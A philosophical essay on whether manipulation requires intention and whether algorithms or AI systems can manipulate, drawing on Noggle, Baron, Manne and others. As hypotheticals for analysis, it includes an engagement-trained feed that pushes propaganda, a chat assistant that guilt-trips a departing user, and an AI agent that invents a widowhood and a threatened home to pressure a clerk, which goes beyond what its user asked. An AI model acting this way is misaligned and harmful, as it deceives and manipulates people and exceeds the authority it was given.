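# Does manipulation require intention, and can machines have it?

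## The argument and the concepts it rests on

In everyday use, manipulation is influencing what a person thinks, feels or does by means other than good reasons or force. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, but most who have tried to give one agree that a manipulator must intend to influence the other person. Journalists, activists and academics also commonly apply the word to machines, especially the programs that choose what people see online. This usage is hard to reconcile with the requirement of intention, because it is far from obvious that such programs intend anything.

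*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. An engineer at Instagram builds a program to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The program cannot observe interest directly, so it relies on how long users stay with a video before scrolling on and how often they click on the advertisements. Training adjusts the program until it scores well on both measures. It then shows Americans of every political persuasion extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but cannot look away. Both groups watch and click a great deal, which is all that the training rewarded. The engineer did not foresee this result.

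Something may seem to have manipulated these viewers, at least the ones who watched in disgust, but it is unclear who or what. The engineer wanted to show people things they already cared about, and the company, as far as we know from the story, had no worse aim. The remaining candidate is the program, but it seems odd to accuse a program of manipulation. Perhaps the viewers weren't manipulated at all, and what happened to them needs another name.

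Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated, and argues that technology can leave people manipulated whether or not it has intentions of its own. Suppose a video site leads a man from one far-right clip to the next until he believes that the Democrats stole an election. On Klenk's view, the man may have a complaint about how he came to believe this, whatever went on inside the program. The argument below is only about what it takes to manipulate someone, so a reader could accept it and still agree with Klenk about the man.

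The argument itself is short. Pepp and her co-authors lay it out in an earlier paper, *Manipulative Machines* (2022), and in outline it runs:

1. Manipulation requires certain intentions on the part of the manipulator.
2. Machines cannot have those intentions, at present or perhaps ever.
3. So machines do not manipulate.

Pepp and her co-authors describe this position without endorsing it. They reject the first premise and define manipulation in a way that does not require intention, a view they summarise in the Cardiff University post.

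Many philosophers take the first premise for granted. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, remarks almost in passing that only agents can manipulate us, strictly speaking. But "certain intentions" is vague, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two meanings. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions and act on them. The specific requirement is that the manipulator must have an intention with a particular content, such as the intention to make the other person believe or feel something inappropriate. The strong mens rea condition is a specific requirement, on which an influence is manipulation only if the influencer intends to steer or deceive the target. ("Mens rea", Latin for "guilty mind", is the legal term for the state of mind that an offence requires.)

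A defender of the argument must use the same sense of "intention" in both premises. According to the Cardiff University post, most philosophers in the field allow the manipulator's intention to be unconscious. Someone who relies on that broad sense in the first premise cannot then support the second by pointing out that machines are not conscious, because that assumes intention must be conscious.

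The second premise also combines two claims, that machines do not yet have intentions and that they never could. The "not yet" claim is about existing machines, so it could be true of one system and false of its successor, and it has to be rechecked whenever the technology changes. The "never" claim is about what a machine is. Its defender has to say what an intention requires, perhaps a living body or consciousness, and why no machine could have it. A more impressive machine would count against this claim only if it met that requirement. The first claim leads to the conclusion that no existing machine manipulates, and the second to the conclusion that no possible machine could. Pepp and her co-authors keep to the "not yet" question in their post, which concerns machines short of a sentient AI.

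### Manipulation and its neighbours

Philosophers usually explain manipulation by contrast with other kinds of influence. Todd imagines two men who try to get money from a woman, Valerie, without manipulating her. Rick, who works for a charity, gives her what he takes to be the moral reasons to help people in need, which is rational persuasion. Cody tells her "your money or your life", which is coercion because he makes the consequences of refusing so bad that she can hardly refuse.

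The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates manipulation with Irving, who wants Tonya to drop her plan in favour of his. Reasons have failed and he is unwilling to use force, so he makes her feel guilty for preferring her own plan, nags her, or leads her to doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. There is no sharp line between Irving's case and Cody's. The same entry quotes an early discussion by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King of a doctor who lets it be known that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is the best course, but does so to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but possible.

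The relation between deception and manipulation is less clear. Todd borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which travellers ask a man at a fork in the road the way to Pinsk, and he sends them to Minsk. He deceives them, yet most people would hesitate to say that he manipulates them. Rudinow's explanation is that the man exploits a goal the travellers already have and does not try to give them a new one. But Todd doubts this, because a man who changed their destination by inventing a road accident would still seem only to have duped them. Todd suggests instead that the trick is too crude to be manipulation, because it requires no special knowledge of the travellers, only the general knowledge that people trust directions. Much manipulation also involves no deception, as when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone.

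Not all influence other than persuasion, coercion and plain lying is manipulation. People dress up for interviews and wear cologne on dates, hoping to make an impression that has little to do with reasons, and few would call them manipulators. Philosophers dispute what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most proposals into three families, which describe manipulation as bypassing the target's reasoning, tricking the target into a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, or putting pressure on the target. None of these settles whether intention is necessary. Contrasting manipulation with coercion doesn't settle it either, because, as Jongepier and Klenk observe, whatever one decides about intention in manipulation will presumably hold for coercion too.

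"Manipulate" also has a mechanical sense, in which a pilot manipulates an aircraft's controls and an industrial robot manipulates car parts. The argument is not about this sense.

### One fire, four states of mind

The argument takes its idea of a required state of mind from human wrongdoing, and criminal law has the most developed vocabulary for it. Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, compare two people who light backyard fires of the same size, each of which spreads to a neighbour's house. Annette intended the fire to spread, while Blane meant only to burn some brush. In California, on their account, Annette could go to prison for three to eight years for arson, while Blane would face at most six years for unlawfully causing a fire, and possibly only a fine.

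Annette and Blane are some way apart on a scale of four degrees of culpability. The usual American definitions come from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute first drafted in 1962. Most states now base their codes on it at least in part. Annette acts with purpose, because burning the house is her conscious object. Blane's place on the scale depends on his state of mind, even if his actions stay the same. If he only wants to be rid of the brush but is aware that the flames are practically certain to reach the house, he acts with knowledge. If he sees a serious and unjustifiable risk that they will and lights the fire anyway, he is reckless. If the risk never crosses his mind, though a reasonable person would have noticed the wind and the dry grass, he is negligent. A mere accident falls below all four degrees.

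People's ordinary judgments follow the scale fairly well, but in an experiment that Giffin and Lombrozo review, Shen and colleagues found that people did only slightly better than chance at telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct. The law also has offences that require no particular state of mind. A driver with a broken speedometer can get a speeding ticket even if the mistake was blameless. Defining manipulation purely by its effect on the target would treat it much like speeding, because the manipulator's state of mind would not matter.

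The same scale applies to the propaganda feed. An engineer who built it to stir up insurrection would act with purpose. One who wanted only long viewing times, but was practically certain from test results that the feed would show propaganda, would act with knowledge. An engineer who saw warning signs and released the feed anyway would be reckless, and one who skipped a test that any competent colleague would have run would be negligent. The engineer in the original story is negligent at worst, and perhaps not even that, since it is unclear from the story whether anyone should have foreseen the result.

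Under the strong mens rea condition, only the first of these engineers is a manipulator with respect to the propaganda. But an engineer who aims for long viewing times does intend to keep people watching, and whether that counts as an intention to steer them in the relevant sense depends on which intentions the first premise covers by "certain intentions".

Purpose differs from knowledge because an intention guides what a person does. Annette picks a spot near the fence and waits for the right wind so that the house will burn. If Blane had merely known that the house would burn, he would have done neither, and he would have kept burning his brush even if the wind had turned. An intention, in this sense, is a state of aiming at an outcome, not merely foreseeing it.

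Philosophers also use the word "intentional" in a much wider sense, for any state that is about something. The belief that it is raining is an intentional state because it is about the rain, and so is the wish that it would stop. "Intentionality" often means this aboutness, but Jongepier and Klenk use it for the capacity to form intentions. Since intentions are only one kind of intentional state, a defender of the second premise can argue in two ways. They can say that nothing in a machine is about anything, so it has no beliefs or wishes and, for the same reason, no intentions. Or, more modestly, they can grant that a machine may hold something like a belief, such as a stored estimate of what a user will watch next, and deny only that it aims at anything.

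### Tool or manipulator

People who accept the argument can still find a great deal wrong with what machines do to us. Jongepier and Klenk explain that if technology cannot have intentions, it is at best an instrument that a person or organisation uses to manipulate. On this view, the instrument may make the manipulation more effective, and may even change how much blame the human deserves, but it does not change whether there was manipulation.

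Many cases easily fit this description. In 2016 Alexander Nix, then head of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, boasted of a psychological model of every adult in the United States that a campaign could use to fit its message to the listener's personality. Jongepier and Klenk warn that the effect of such profiling is hard to measure and open to question. Still, if a campaign manipulated voters this way, the campaign was the manipulator and the model was its tool. Human beings also acted deliberately in an experiment that Klenk cites (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock 2014), where their changes to the Facebook feed measurably influenced users' emotional states.

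Pepp and her co-authors chose the propaganda feed because it is different. A tool of manipulation needs a manipulator to use it, and here no human being had the propaganda in mind. Calling the program itself a manipulator means saying that it manipulated the viewers whatever the people behind it intended, which the argument rules out. Anyone who accepts the argument and also clears the engineer and the company of manipulation has to conclude that there was no manipulator.

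### Three kinds of machine

The second premise may be easier to believe of some machines than of others. The simplest case is a feed-ranking algorithm, such as the engineer's program in the story, which chooses what a user sees next. These algorithms typically estimate how likely the user is to click on or keep watching each candidate video or post, put the most likely ones at the top, and learn from what the user then does.

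A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, and then train further to give helpful replies. Such an assistant might answer a user's goodbye by telling her how lonely it will be without her. If a friend said this to keep her from leaving, she might well call it a guilt trip. The assistant can also produce sentences about its own aims, which a feed-ranking algorithm ordinarily cannot, but whether those sentences describe anything that guides its replies is a separate question.

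Klenk uses "software agent" broadly enough to include recommender systems, but the term now more often means a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It makes a plan, sends messages or operates other software, checks the results and revises the plan. Suppose a customer tells such an agent to get her phone bill reduced. After two polite requests fail, it writes to the company's clerk that she is recently widowed and close to losing her home. Both claims are false, and she didn't ask the agent to make them.

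## What a manipulator must have in mind

The first premise of the argument says that a manipulator needs "certain intentions". Philosophers who accept it disagree about which ones, and most of their proposals come down to four. To manipulate someone, a person must intend:

1. that the target form a false belief;
2. that the target fall short of some ideal for beliefs, desires or emotions;
3. that the influence stay hidden from the target; or
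4. only that the target do something, as long as the person also takes too little care over how she gets him to do it.

A machine might lack one of these intentions but have another, so anyone who uses the argument has to choose which one manipulation requires. Guilt trips are a good test case because people commonly call them manipulative and the proposals differ on whether they are.

Suppose Margaret wants her grown-up son Tom to spend Christmas with her, but he has told her he is going to his girlfriend's parents this year. On the phone, Margaret mentions that she will be eating alone, that the house is very quiet these days, and that his late father loved having everyone round the table. All of this is true. Tom knows exactly what she is doing, feels dreadful anyway, and cancels his train ticket.

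### Margaret's phone call

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive. On a view like his, Margaret seems innocent, because she said nothing false. A defender of the view could answer that feeling guilty involves believing, at some level, that one has done wrong, and Tom has done nothing wrong by going away for one Christmas. If Margaret knows this and still wants him to feel guilty, she intends him to believe something false. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't apply to the teenager who nags for a phone, because he wants his parents to believe only that the nagging will continue, which is true.

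In the influential account Noggle (1996) gives in *Manipulative Actions*, people have three psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion, and to act manipulatively is to try to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting. The account therefore covers much more than false belief. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that are relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make a fact stand out only as much as it matters.

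In one of Noggle's examples, a chemist and a rival are competing for the same person's affection, and the chemist has an annoying habit of brooding about his work over dinner. At dinner with both of them, the rival mentions a new finding in his field, knowing that he will get lost in thought and spoil his chances. The finding is real, and the chemist may even be grateful to hear of it. On Noggle's account, this is still manipulation because the rival intends to distract him from what she takes to be the situation at hand.

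The last clause is important because the ideals that count for Noggle are the influencer's own. Suppose that Margaret and Tom take turns over Christmas, and that she had him last year. If she knows that it isn't her turn, and wants her loneliness to weigh more with Tom than she thinks it should, she manipulates him. But if she honestly believes that a son belongs with his widowed mother at Christmas, she is only trying to make him feel what she thinks he ought to feel, and Noggle would not call that manipulation. He accepts this consequence for people who sulk because they sincerely think they deserve more attention. He writes that accusing them of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing someone of lying when he says what he honestly but wrongly believes. He even accepts it for a sincere racist who tries to stir up racial fears, whose vice is not manipulation, though he may well be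 worse than a manipulator.

This is hard to accept from Tom's point of view. He hears the same words over the phone whether or not Margaret is sincere, and they put the same pressure on him.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition doesn't require the manipulator to have any particular state of mind. Jongepier and Klenk point out that a defender could instead require her to intend the influence to be hidden, whether or not it turns out to be. Margaret doesn't count as a manipulator under either version if she doesn't mind Tom seeing what she is doing, and she has little reason to mind, since guilt often works on people who recognize the tactic.

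Tom could have gone to his girlfriend's parents and put up with a bad conscience. That is much milder than a robber's threat to kill him, so a defender can't easily dismiss an open guilt trip as coercion. Gregory Whitfield's version requires less secrecy. The manipulator's methods need only obscure her intentions and let her deny them. Margaret could say that she was just telling Tom about her plans. But a mother who rang every evening and begged him to come could not deny her intentions, and many people would call her manipulative too.

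The remaining proposal, from Marcia Baron (2014), is that Margaret must aim to get Tom to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. If she uses whatever will work, without caring whether it is a fair way to treat him, she manipulates him, even if nothing she says is false and he sees through all of it.

Baron and Noggle disagree most clearly about a version of Margaret who has never asked herself whether Tom owes her the visit. She wants him home and says the things that have always brought him home. She has no opinion about how guilty he ought to feel, so she can't be trying to make him feel guiltier than that. This means she doesn't meet Noggle's requirement for manipulation, though she does meet Baron's. People like her are probably more common than schemers, which is a point in Baron's favour.

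### Intent and recklessness

Neither of Baron's two components mentions manipulation. An act can be intentional under one description and not under another, so a manipulator needn't intend the act as manipulation. A man who drives to work intends to get there. He may know that he is also wearing down his tyres, but that isn't why he drives. Similarly, Margaret intends to get Tom home for Christmas, and what she does is manipulation, but she need never have thought of it as that. Few people think of what they are setting out to do as manipulation. A definition that required them to would also be circular, because we'd have to know what manipulation is before we could say what they intended.

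Baron thinks a manipulator must have an aim. She imagines someone who apologises for manipulating a friend and adds that she didn't mean to and hadn't realised she was doing it. Jongepier and Klenk report that Baron finds the apology strange because it suggests that manipulation can be unintentional. But the first excuse is stranger than the second. It sounds false because the speaker did mean to get her friend to do something, though she may well not have realised what she was doing. Baron herself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a manipulator needn't be aware of having the intention. If so, the oddness of the apology is evidence that manipulators must aim at something, but not that they must know what they are aiming at.

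The thoughtless Margaret never considers that she might be treating Tom unfairly, so under the Model Penal Code she is negligent, not reckless. Baron must either use "reckless" more loosely than the Code does or accept that this Margaret doesn't manipulate Tom. The looser use seems closer to Baron's purpose, since people who care too little about how they treat others often fail to notice how they are treating them. Klenk bases a definition of manipulation on this kind of fault. Whether a machine could owe anyone such care is a separate question.

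In an earlier paper, "Manipulativeness" (2003), Baron describes the fault as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a disposition that goes too far in one direction when virtue lies in the middle. The virtue concerns how much, in what ways and for what ends we try to influence other people. The manipulative person goes too far, while a person at the opposite extreme keeps useful advice to himself or lets a drunken guest drive home because he thinks it is none of his business. Baron describes the attitude behind the vice as either a failure to see others as rational beings or "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them ..." (quoted in Cohen 2025, *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*).

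The impatience fits Margaret rather well. She doesn't think Tom is stupid. She could have asked him to change his plans and listened to his answer, but that would have taken longer, and he might have said no.

Still, this vice isn't specific to manipulation. A robber also goes too far in influencing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same is true of someone who keeps offering perfectly rational arguments to a person who has made it clear that they are unwelcome. Vices also belong to people's characters, while the first premise is about particular acts. A considerate mother can still send her son on a guilt trip once in thirty years. Baron's vice helps explain why manipulative people are objectionable, but to decide whether Margaret manipulated Tom on the phone, we have to go back to what she was aiming at and how much care she took.

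### Joan's presents

The philosopher Kate Manne (2014) uses the case of Joan, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to test how much awareness an aim requires. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. As Manne tells the story, it is plausible both that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this.

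The conclusion depends on how we fill in the details of Joan's case. Suppose she gives her most lavish presents to the nephew who hasn't rung since Easter and a scarf to the niece who visits every week, and that the nephew gets a scarf too once he starts visiting. Then guilt, or the attention that guilt brings, guides Joan's choices much as the hope of burning the neighbour's house guided Annette's, and it is natural to say that she intends it without knowing that she does. Suppose instead that Joan gives everyone the same lavish presents and would carry on if they caused only delight. Then nothing in her aims at guilt, but it is also much less natural to call her manipulative.

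If that is right, Joan is a counterexample to the claim that manipulation requires *conscious* intention, but not to the claim that it requires intention. Manne herself once took a similar line. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), she treats it as a fairly harmless assumption that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, especially since she thinks that people's intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to them. Jongepier and Klenk read her later work as more radical. They say it puts very little weight on intention and allows for unwitting manipulation.

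Manne does go further later in the 2014 discussion, suggesting that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Suppose Joan's sister points out the pattern, and Joan is mortified and resolves never to make anyone feel guilty again. Next Christmas she sends only cards, writing in each one how very little she needs these days. Her resolution is sincere, but the cards make people feel guilty just as the presents did.

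A defender of the requirement now has to say that Joan intends something that she also intends not to do. People do have conflicting intentions. For example, a man who has sworn off biscuits may unconsciously arrange to be alone in the kitchen so that he can eat some. If Joan's cards are like that, an unconscious intention is enough to explain them. A stricter defender can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, with either the presents or the cards, but then has to explain why her relatives would so readily say that she does.

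Habits are a harder case for the requirement than hidden motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people whose manipulativeness has become part of their personality, and children too young for the complicated intentions that some theories demand. A toddler who has learned that crying at bedtime brings a biscuit surely has no plan to make his father fall short of an ideal for emotions. He might still meet Baron's requirement, because he wants the biscuit and cries to get it. But suppose past biscuits have strengthened the crying into a reflex that occurs whether or not he wants one, with no conscious or unconscious aim guiding it. If this were clearly manipulation, it would refute even the weak requirement, but it isn't clear that it is manipulation.

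Weakening the requirement to cover Joan's case also means that we can't establish an intention by asking the person, because it may be unconscious. The evidence has to come from a pattern of behavior, such as who gets Joan's expensive presents and when she stops giving them. Anyone who accepts that kind of evidence about Joan needs a reason to reject it in other cases.

### Reasons for requiring intention

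Cases alone may not settle the dispute, since each side can deny that the other's examples are manipulation. Defenders of the requirement also appeal to general facts about the morality of manipulation and how we use the word.

Noggle stresses that the same method can be manipulative when one person uses it and harmless when another does. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail to make a friend feel as much sorrow as he thinks they deserve is using ordinary moral persuasion. Someone else could use the same description to pressure a donation out of a man he believes has already given enough. Conditioning can be brainwashing or behaviour therapy. Noggle argues that the difference is the direction in which the influencer intends to move the other person's levers.

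This is a strong argument against any list of inherently manipulative methods, but a weaker one for Noggle's intention requirement. The direction in which an influence actually moves its target can also vary from case to case, so we could judge by that instead of by intention. Jason Hanna, for instance, uses an objective standard for whether a state of mind is faulty, although he still requires the manipulator to use the means intentionally. Noggle resists objective standards partly because nobody has a procedure for deciding what is relevant to a situation or how much anger it calls for. But his own definition is hardly easier to apply. To tell whether Smith has manipulated Jones into a rage, he says, we must know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have.

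He also argues that a rule against manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it, and that people can tell what they intend. But if Manne is right about Joan, she can't tell what she intends. We also have rules against carelessness, which apply even to people who haven't noticed they are being careless. Such rules can still guide them to pay more attention.

Another argument starts from the fact that manipulation is something one person does *to* another. Pollen makes many people miserable, but nobody says that it manipulates them. Cohen observes that when "manipulation" refers to influencing people's psychology, it applies only between persons or in social life. This supports the requirement that a manipulator be capable of intentions, but not that it have any particular intention, because we do many things to each other unintentionally. A guest who praises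 only the soup may insult the person who cooked the main course without meaning to, even though he praised the soup on purpose.

The question, then, is whether manipulating is more like insulting, which can be done by accident, or more like lying, which can't. Noggle models manipulation on lying throughout, but misleading is closely related to lying and doesn't require an intention. If I tell you the time from a clock that I don't realize has stopped, I mislead you without lying. Anyone who relies on the comparison with lying has to show why misleading isn't the better comparison.

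Manipulation can be attempted without success. Noggle counts Satan's temptation of Christ as manipulative although it failed, and Manne uses "manipulative behaviour" for attempts, reserving the verb "manipulated" for those that succeed. Such failures are weak evidence that manipulation requires an aim. Every attempt has an aim, but the same result can come about without one. A woman can try to wake her husband, but she can also wake him by accidentally dropping a saucepan. When an attempt has no effect, its aim seems to be the only thing left that could make it manipulative, but what it would do if it worked could also make it so. A mushroom is poisonous even if nobody eats it, because of what it would do to someone who did. In the same way, a shopping site with a false countdown clock could be manipulative on a day when nobody buys anything.

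The moral argument is that manipulation expresses disrespect, which is an attitude. Noggle holds that the manipulator tries to thwart another person's goals as a rational and moral being, and so treats her as less than a person. Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, makes the related Kantian argument that the manipulator takes over the target's ability to act on reasons and uses it for the manipulator's own ends.

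People can be disrespectful without intending to be. Manne discusses the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly rearranges other people's lives to make them happy, and who convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back. Amélie intends the deception but means no disrespect by it. Manne still finds her behaviour creepy and thinks the people she manipulated would have a fair complaint. Disrespect doesn't even require a deliberate act, since someone can show too little regard for a close friend by forgetting the friend's wedding. If disrespect is what matters, it supports Baron's appeal to a lack of care at least as much as Noggle's appeal to an intention to lead someone astray.

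In the chapter *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen rejects the claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect. He counts many ordinary acts of tact as manipulation, such as calming an insecure guest by non-rational means so that the evening goes smoothly. On his view, disrespect might help explain what is wrong with bad manipulation, but it can't be part of the definition.

The last argument is that we normally criticise Margaret when we say she manipulated Tom. As Jongepier and Klenk present it, manipulation always seems to be a reason for blame or praise, and people often think that only those who can form intentions can be blamed or praised. But we blame careless drivers who intended no harm, so the criticism may be of carelessness. We also call young children's behaviour manipulative when we are inclined to excuse it. And we praise some manipulation, as in the philosopher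 Allen Wood's example of a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence when he could have had security throw the man out.

Noggle thinks manipulation is poorly suited to blame and punishment, because we seldom know a stranger's intentions well enough and usually have better remedies with friends and family. He would rather people examine their own motives. Tying manipulation to intention may therefore secure its link with blame in principle but lead to very little blame in practice.

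### Noggle and Cohen in 2025

None of these arguments shows that manipulation requires a specific intention to lead the target astray, as Noggle held in 1996. In his 2025 book he defends the Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. On this account, trickery induces a faulty belief or other state of mind, while pressure induces akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Tom would be an example of akrasia if he still thought, as he cancelled the train, that he ought to visit his girlfriend's parents. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this explanation of pressure will convince people. One reason for doubt is that Tom may have made no mistake, and simply judged that the trip wasn't worth a month of remorse.

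In 1996 Noggle wrote that an action counts as manipulation "if and only if the relevant intention is present". The Mistake Account, in this short form, describes how the influence works. One could add that the manipulator must intend the mistake or leave that requirement out, since people often induce mistakes in each other by accident. The short form supports the first premise only if someone adds the requirement and argues for it.

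In his book's chapter on the anatomy of manipulation, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept with ten criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case. Two concern intention. One is whether the influencer intends to influence someone as though operating a mechanism, and the other is how intense the intention is. Other criteria include exploiting a psychological vulnerability, a lack of transparency, and influencing someone for one's own sake. Margaret exploits a vulnerability for her own sake but does so fairly openly, so on this account she is a good but not perfect example of a manipulator.

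If no criterion is necessary, then intention isn't, and the first premise is false as it stands. Yet Cohen's opening chapter describes manipulations as a subset of the actions that aim at influencing people, and calls this more or less uncontroversial. The two statements are consistent if manipulation always requires the aim of influencing someone, and only the more specific intention to operate the person like a machine is optional. On that reading, Cohen keeps the first of Baron's two components and makes everything else a matter of degree. If Cohen means strictly that no criterion is necessary, even the aim can be missing. An influence with enough of the other features would then still be manipulation, though a less typical case, and the argument could show at most that machines are not typical manipulators.

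## Defining manipulation without the manipulator's mind

A guilt trip can put the same pressure on its target whether or not the person behind it is sincere. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by what the influence does to the target, and leave out the influencer's state of mind. Anyone who accepts an influence-centred account rejects the argument's first premise.

Anne Barnhill's *What Is Manipulation?* (2014) keeps Noggle's ideals for belief, desire and emotion but drops his requirement that the manipulator intend a departure from them. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of those ideals in a way that is typically or probably bad for her. *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (Klenk 2021) retells one of Barnhill's cases, which is a problem for Noggle. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father,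 Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels terribly guilty and cancels. He manipulates her under Barnhill's definition if the trip doesn't deserve that much guilt, but not under Noggle's 1996 account, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel that guilty.

Allen Wood (2014), in *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation*, describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts people's rational decision-making and disrupts the ways of choosing they would endorse if they thought clearly about them. He accepts that, on this account, manipulation can occur without a manipulator, and gives markets and advertising as examples. Wood finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that much advertising manipulates us without deceiving anyone (quoted in Klenk). Baron replies that advertising does have manipulators,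 namely the advertisers.

Baron is surely right about a perfume poster, which somebody designed to make people want perfume. Markets are a harder case for her. Suppose a few supermarkets happen to keep sweets beside the till and earn slightly more because tired parents give in there. Over the years the other shops copy the successful ones or close, and the managers who copy them think only that this is how a supermarket should look. A similar process can happen much faster online. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes automated A/B tests, in which a program randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and then installs whichever works better. The designer may want only a good page but end up with one that exploits its users.

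### Mud on Jane's cheek

These definitions seem to wrongly count accidents as manipulation. Suppose Jane cycles to work in the rain and arrives with mud on her cheek, which she hasn't noticed. In a meeting, a colleague takes her for a careless person and, without quite knowing why, votes against her proposal, which would have saved his department a lot of money. The mud has made him attend to something irrelevant, and he is worse off for it. Barnhill's definition, as it stands, seems to imply that Jane manipulated him. But Jane did nothing to her colleague, and she lost her proposal because of the mud.

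Pepp and her co-authors give a similar example in their Cardiff University post. Daniel, three months sober, has recently left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks a lot like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the early days of the relationship. Seeing the stranger changed what Daniel wants without engaging his reasoning, yet nobody would say the stranger manipulated him.

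A definition that excluded these cases by counting only what people do, not how they look, would still wrongly include an example from *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025). Alice has been scrolling through photos of her friends at parties and feels worse and worse about her evenings at home. Just then her friend Brandon messages to invite her to a concert, and she accepts in a state that falls well short of the ideals. Brandon acted, and he meant to get her to come, but he didn't manipulate her, because he had no idea how she was feeling.

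Defenders of the intention requirement can easily explain all three cases. Jane and the stranger weren't trying to influence anybody, and Brandon wasn't trying to exploit Alice's mood. The requirement's ability to explain these cases is probably the best reason for accepting the first premise, and according to Pepp and her co-authors it is why few philosophers have tried to define manipulation without mentioning intention.

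### The explanatory condition

Pepp and her co-authors exclude accidents differently, with an explanatory condition. It applies to any X, whether a person, an animal, an institution or a machine, with a behaviour or feature that influences some Y. The influence counts as manipulation only if X has that behaviour or feature partly because it tends to influence Y, or others "relevantly like Y", in that way. To apply the condition, we identify the feature and its influence, then ask why X has that feature.

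In Jane's case, the feature is the mud on her cheek, and the influence is that it makes people think less of her. The mud is there because a lorry drove through a puddle, and it would have been there even if mud made people think better of her, so she doesn't manipulate her colleague. But suppose Jane sees the mud in a mirror and leaves it because people are kind to a bedraggled cyclist. Then its effect on them is part of the reason it is still there, and the condition is met. Ordinary deliberate manipulation also meets the condition, because intending an effect is one way for that effect to explain a behaviour.

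The stranger looks the way he does because of his genes and his haircut, not because of how Daniel is likely to react. Graff observes that Brandon would have sent the same message at the same moment even if it hadn't affected Alice this way.

Joan's presents, by contrast, meet the condition if she gives the lavish ones where they will cause guilt. Their tendency to cause guilt then helps explain why she gives them, whether or not she knows it. The toddler whose crying has become a reflex also meets the condition. He may no longer be aiming at anything, but he cries because crying has worked on his father.

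With the propaganda feed, the behaviour is showing people videos that call for insurrection, and the influence is that they watch more of them than they would have chosen to on reflection. In training, the program showed users many different videos, and whenever a choice kept them watching, the training made similar choices more likely. Propaganda kept users watching, partly by frightening or disgusting them, and this effect is part of the reason the program now shows it. The words "relevantly like Y" cover a woman who opened her account this morning. The program has never observed her, but shows her the videos because they worked on other people. A feed that lists friends' posts in order of time might show her the same video with the same effect, but only because her cousin posted it at eight o'clock.

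Training rewarded long viewing, not fear or disgust, but these emotions help explain why the program chose the propaganda, because they keep many people watching it. This is true even if nobody measured them. They would explain nothing if they merely accompanied long viewing, like the colour of the balls in an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A toy sorts balls by size, and the smallest balls all happen to be green. Only green balls reach the bottom, but their colour doesn't explain why. With a good documentary, the explanation for the program's choice would be that people had good reason to watch. The same program could therefore manipulate with one recommendation and not with the next.

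The explanatory condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. A teacher who explains something clearly, partly because clear explanations tend to make pupils believe her, meets the condition without manipulating anyone. Pepp and her co-authors exclude her by also requiring that the influence tend to bypass rational decision-making. This second requirement is also only necessary, so an influence could meet both and still not be manipulation. The explanatory condition can therefore show that Jane is not a manipulator, but it can't show that the feed is one. The Cardiff University post nevertheless concludes that algorithms really can manipulate people. A defender of the first premise will answer that an intention is still missing.

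Even so, the condition weakens the case for the first premise. The examples of Jane, Daniel and Brandon seemed to show that manipulation requires intention. But if a condition that doesn't mention intention excludes them equally well, they show only that manipulation isn't accidental.

### Cries, orchids and dimples

Some features exist because of their influence on others, yet don't look like manipulation. A newborn cries because, over many generations, crying brought adults to babies who needed them. The newborn has no plan, and parents find the sound almost impossible to ignore. But parents usually learn something true and important from the cry, that the baby is hungry or in pain, so it probably doesn't make them fall short of any ideal.

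An orchid that mimics a female wasp deceives the male, which tries to mate with the flower and carries off its pollen. The flower has its shape and scent because they fooled earlier wasps, so it meets the explanatory condition. But a wasp has little rational decision-making to bypass, so Pepp and her co-authors needn't call the orchid a manipulator.

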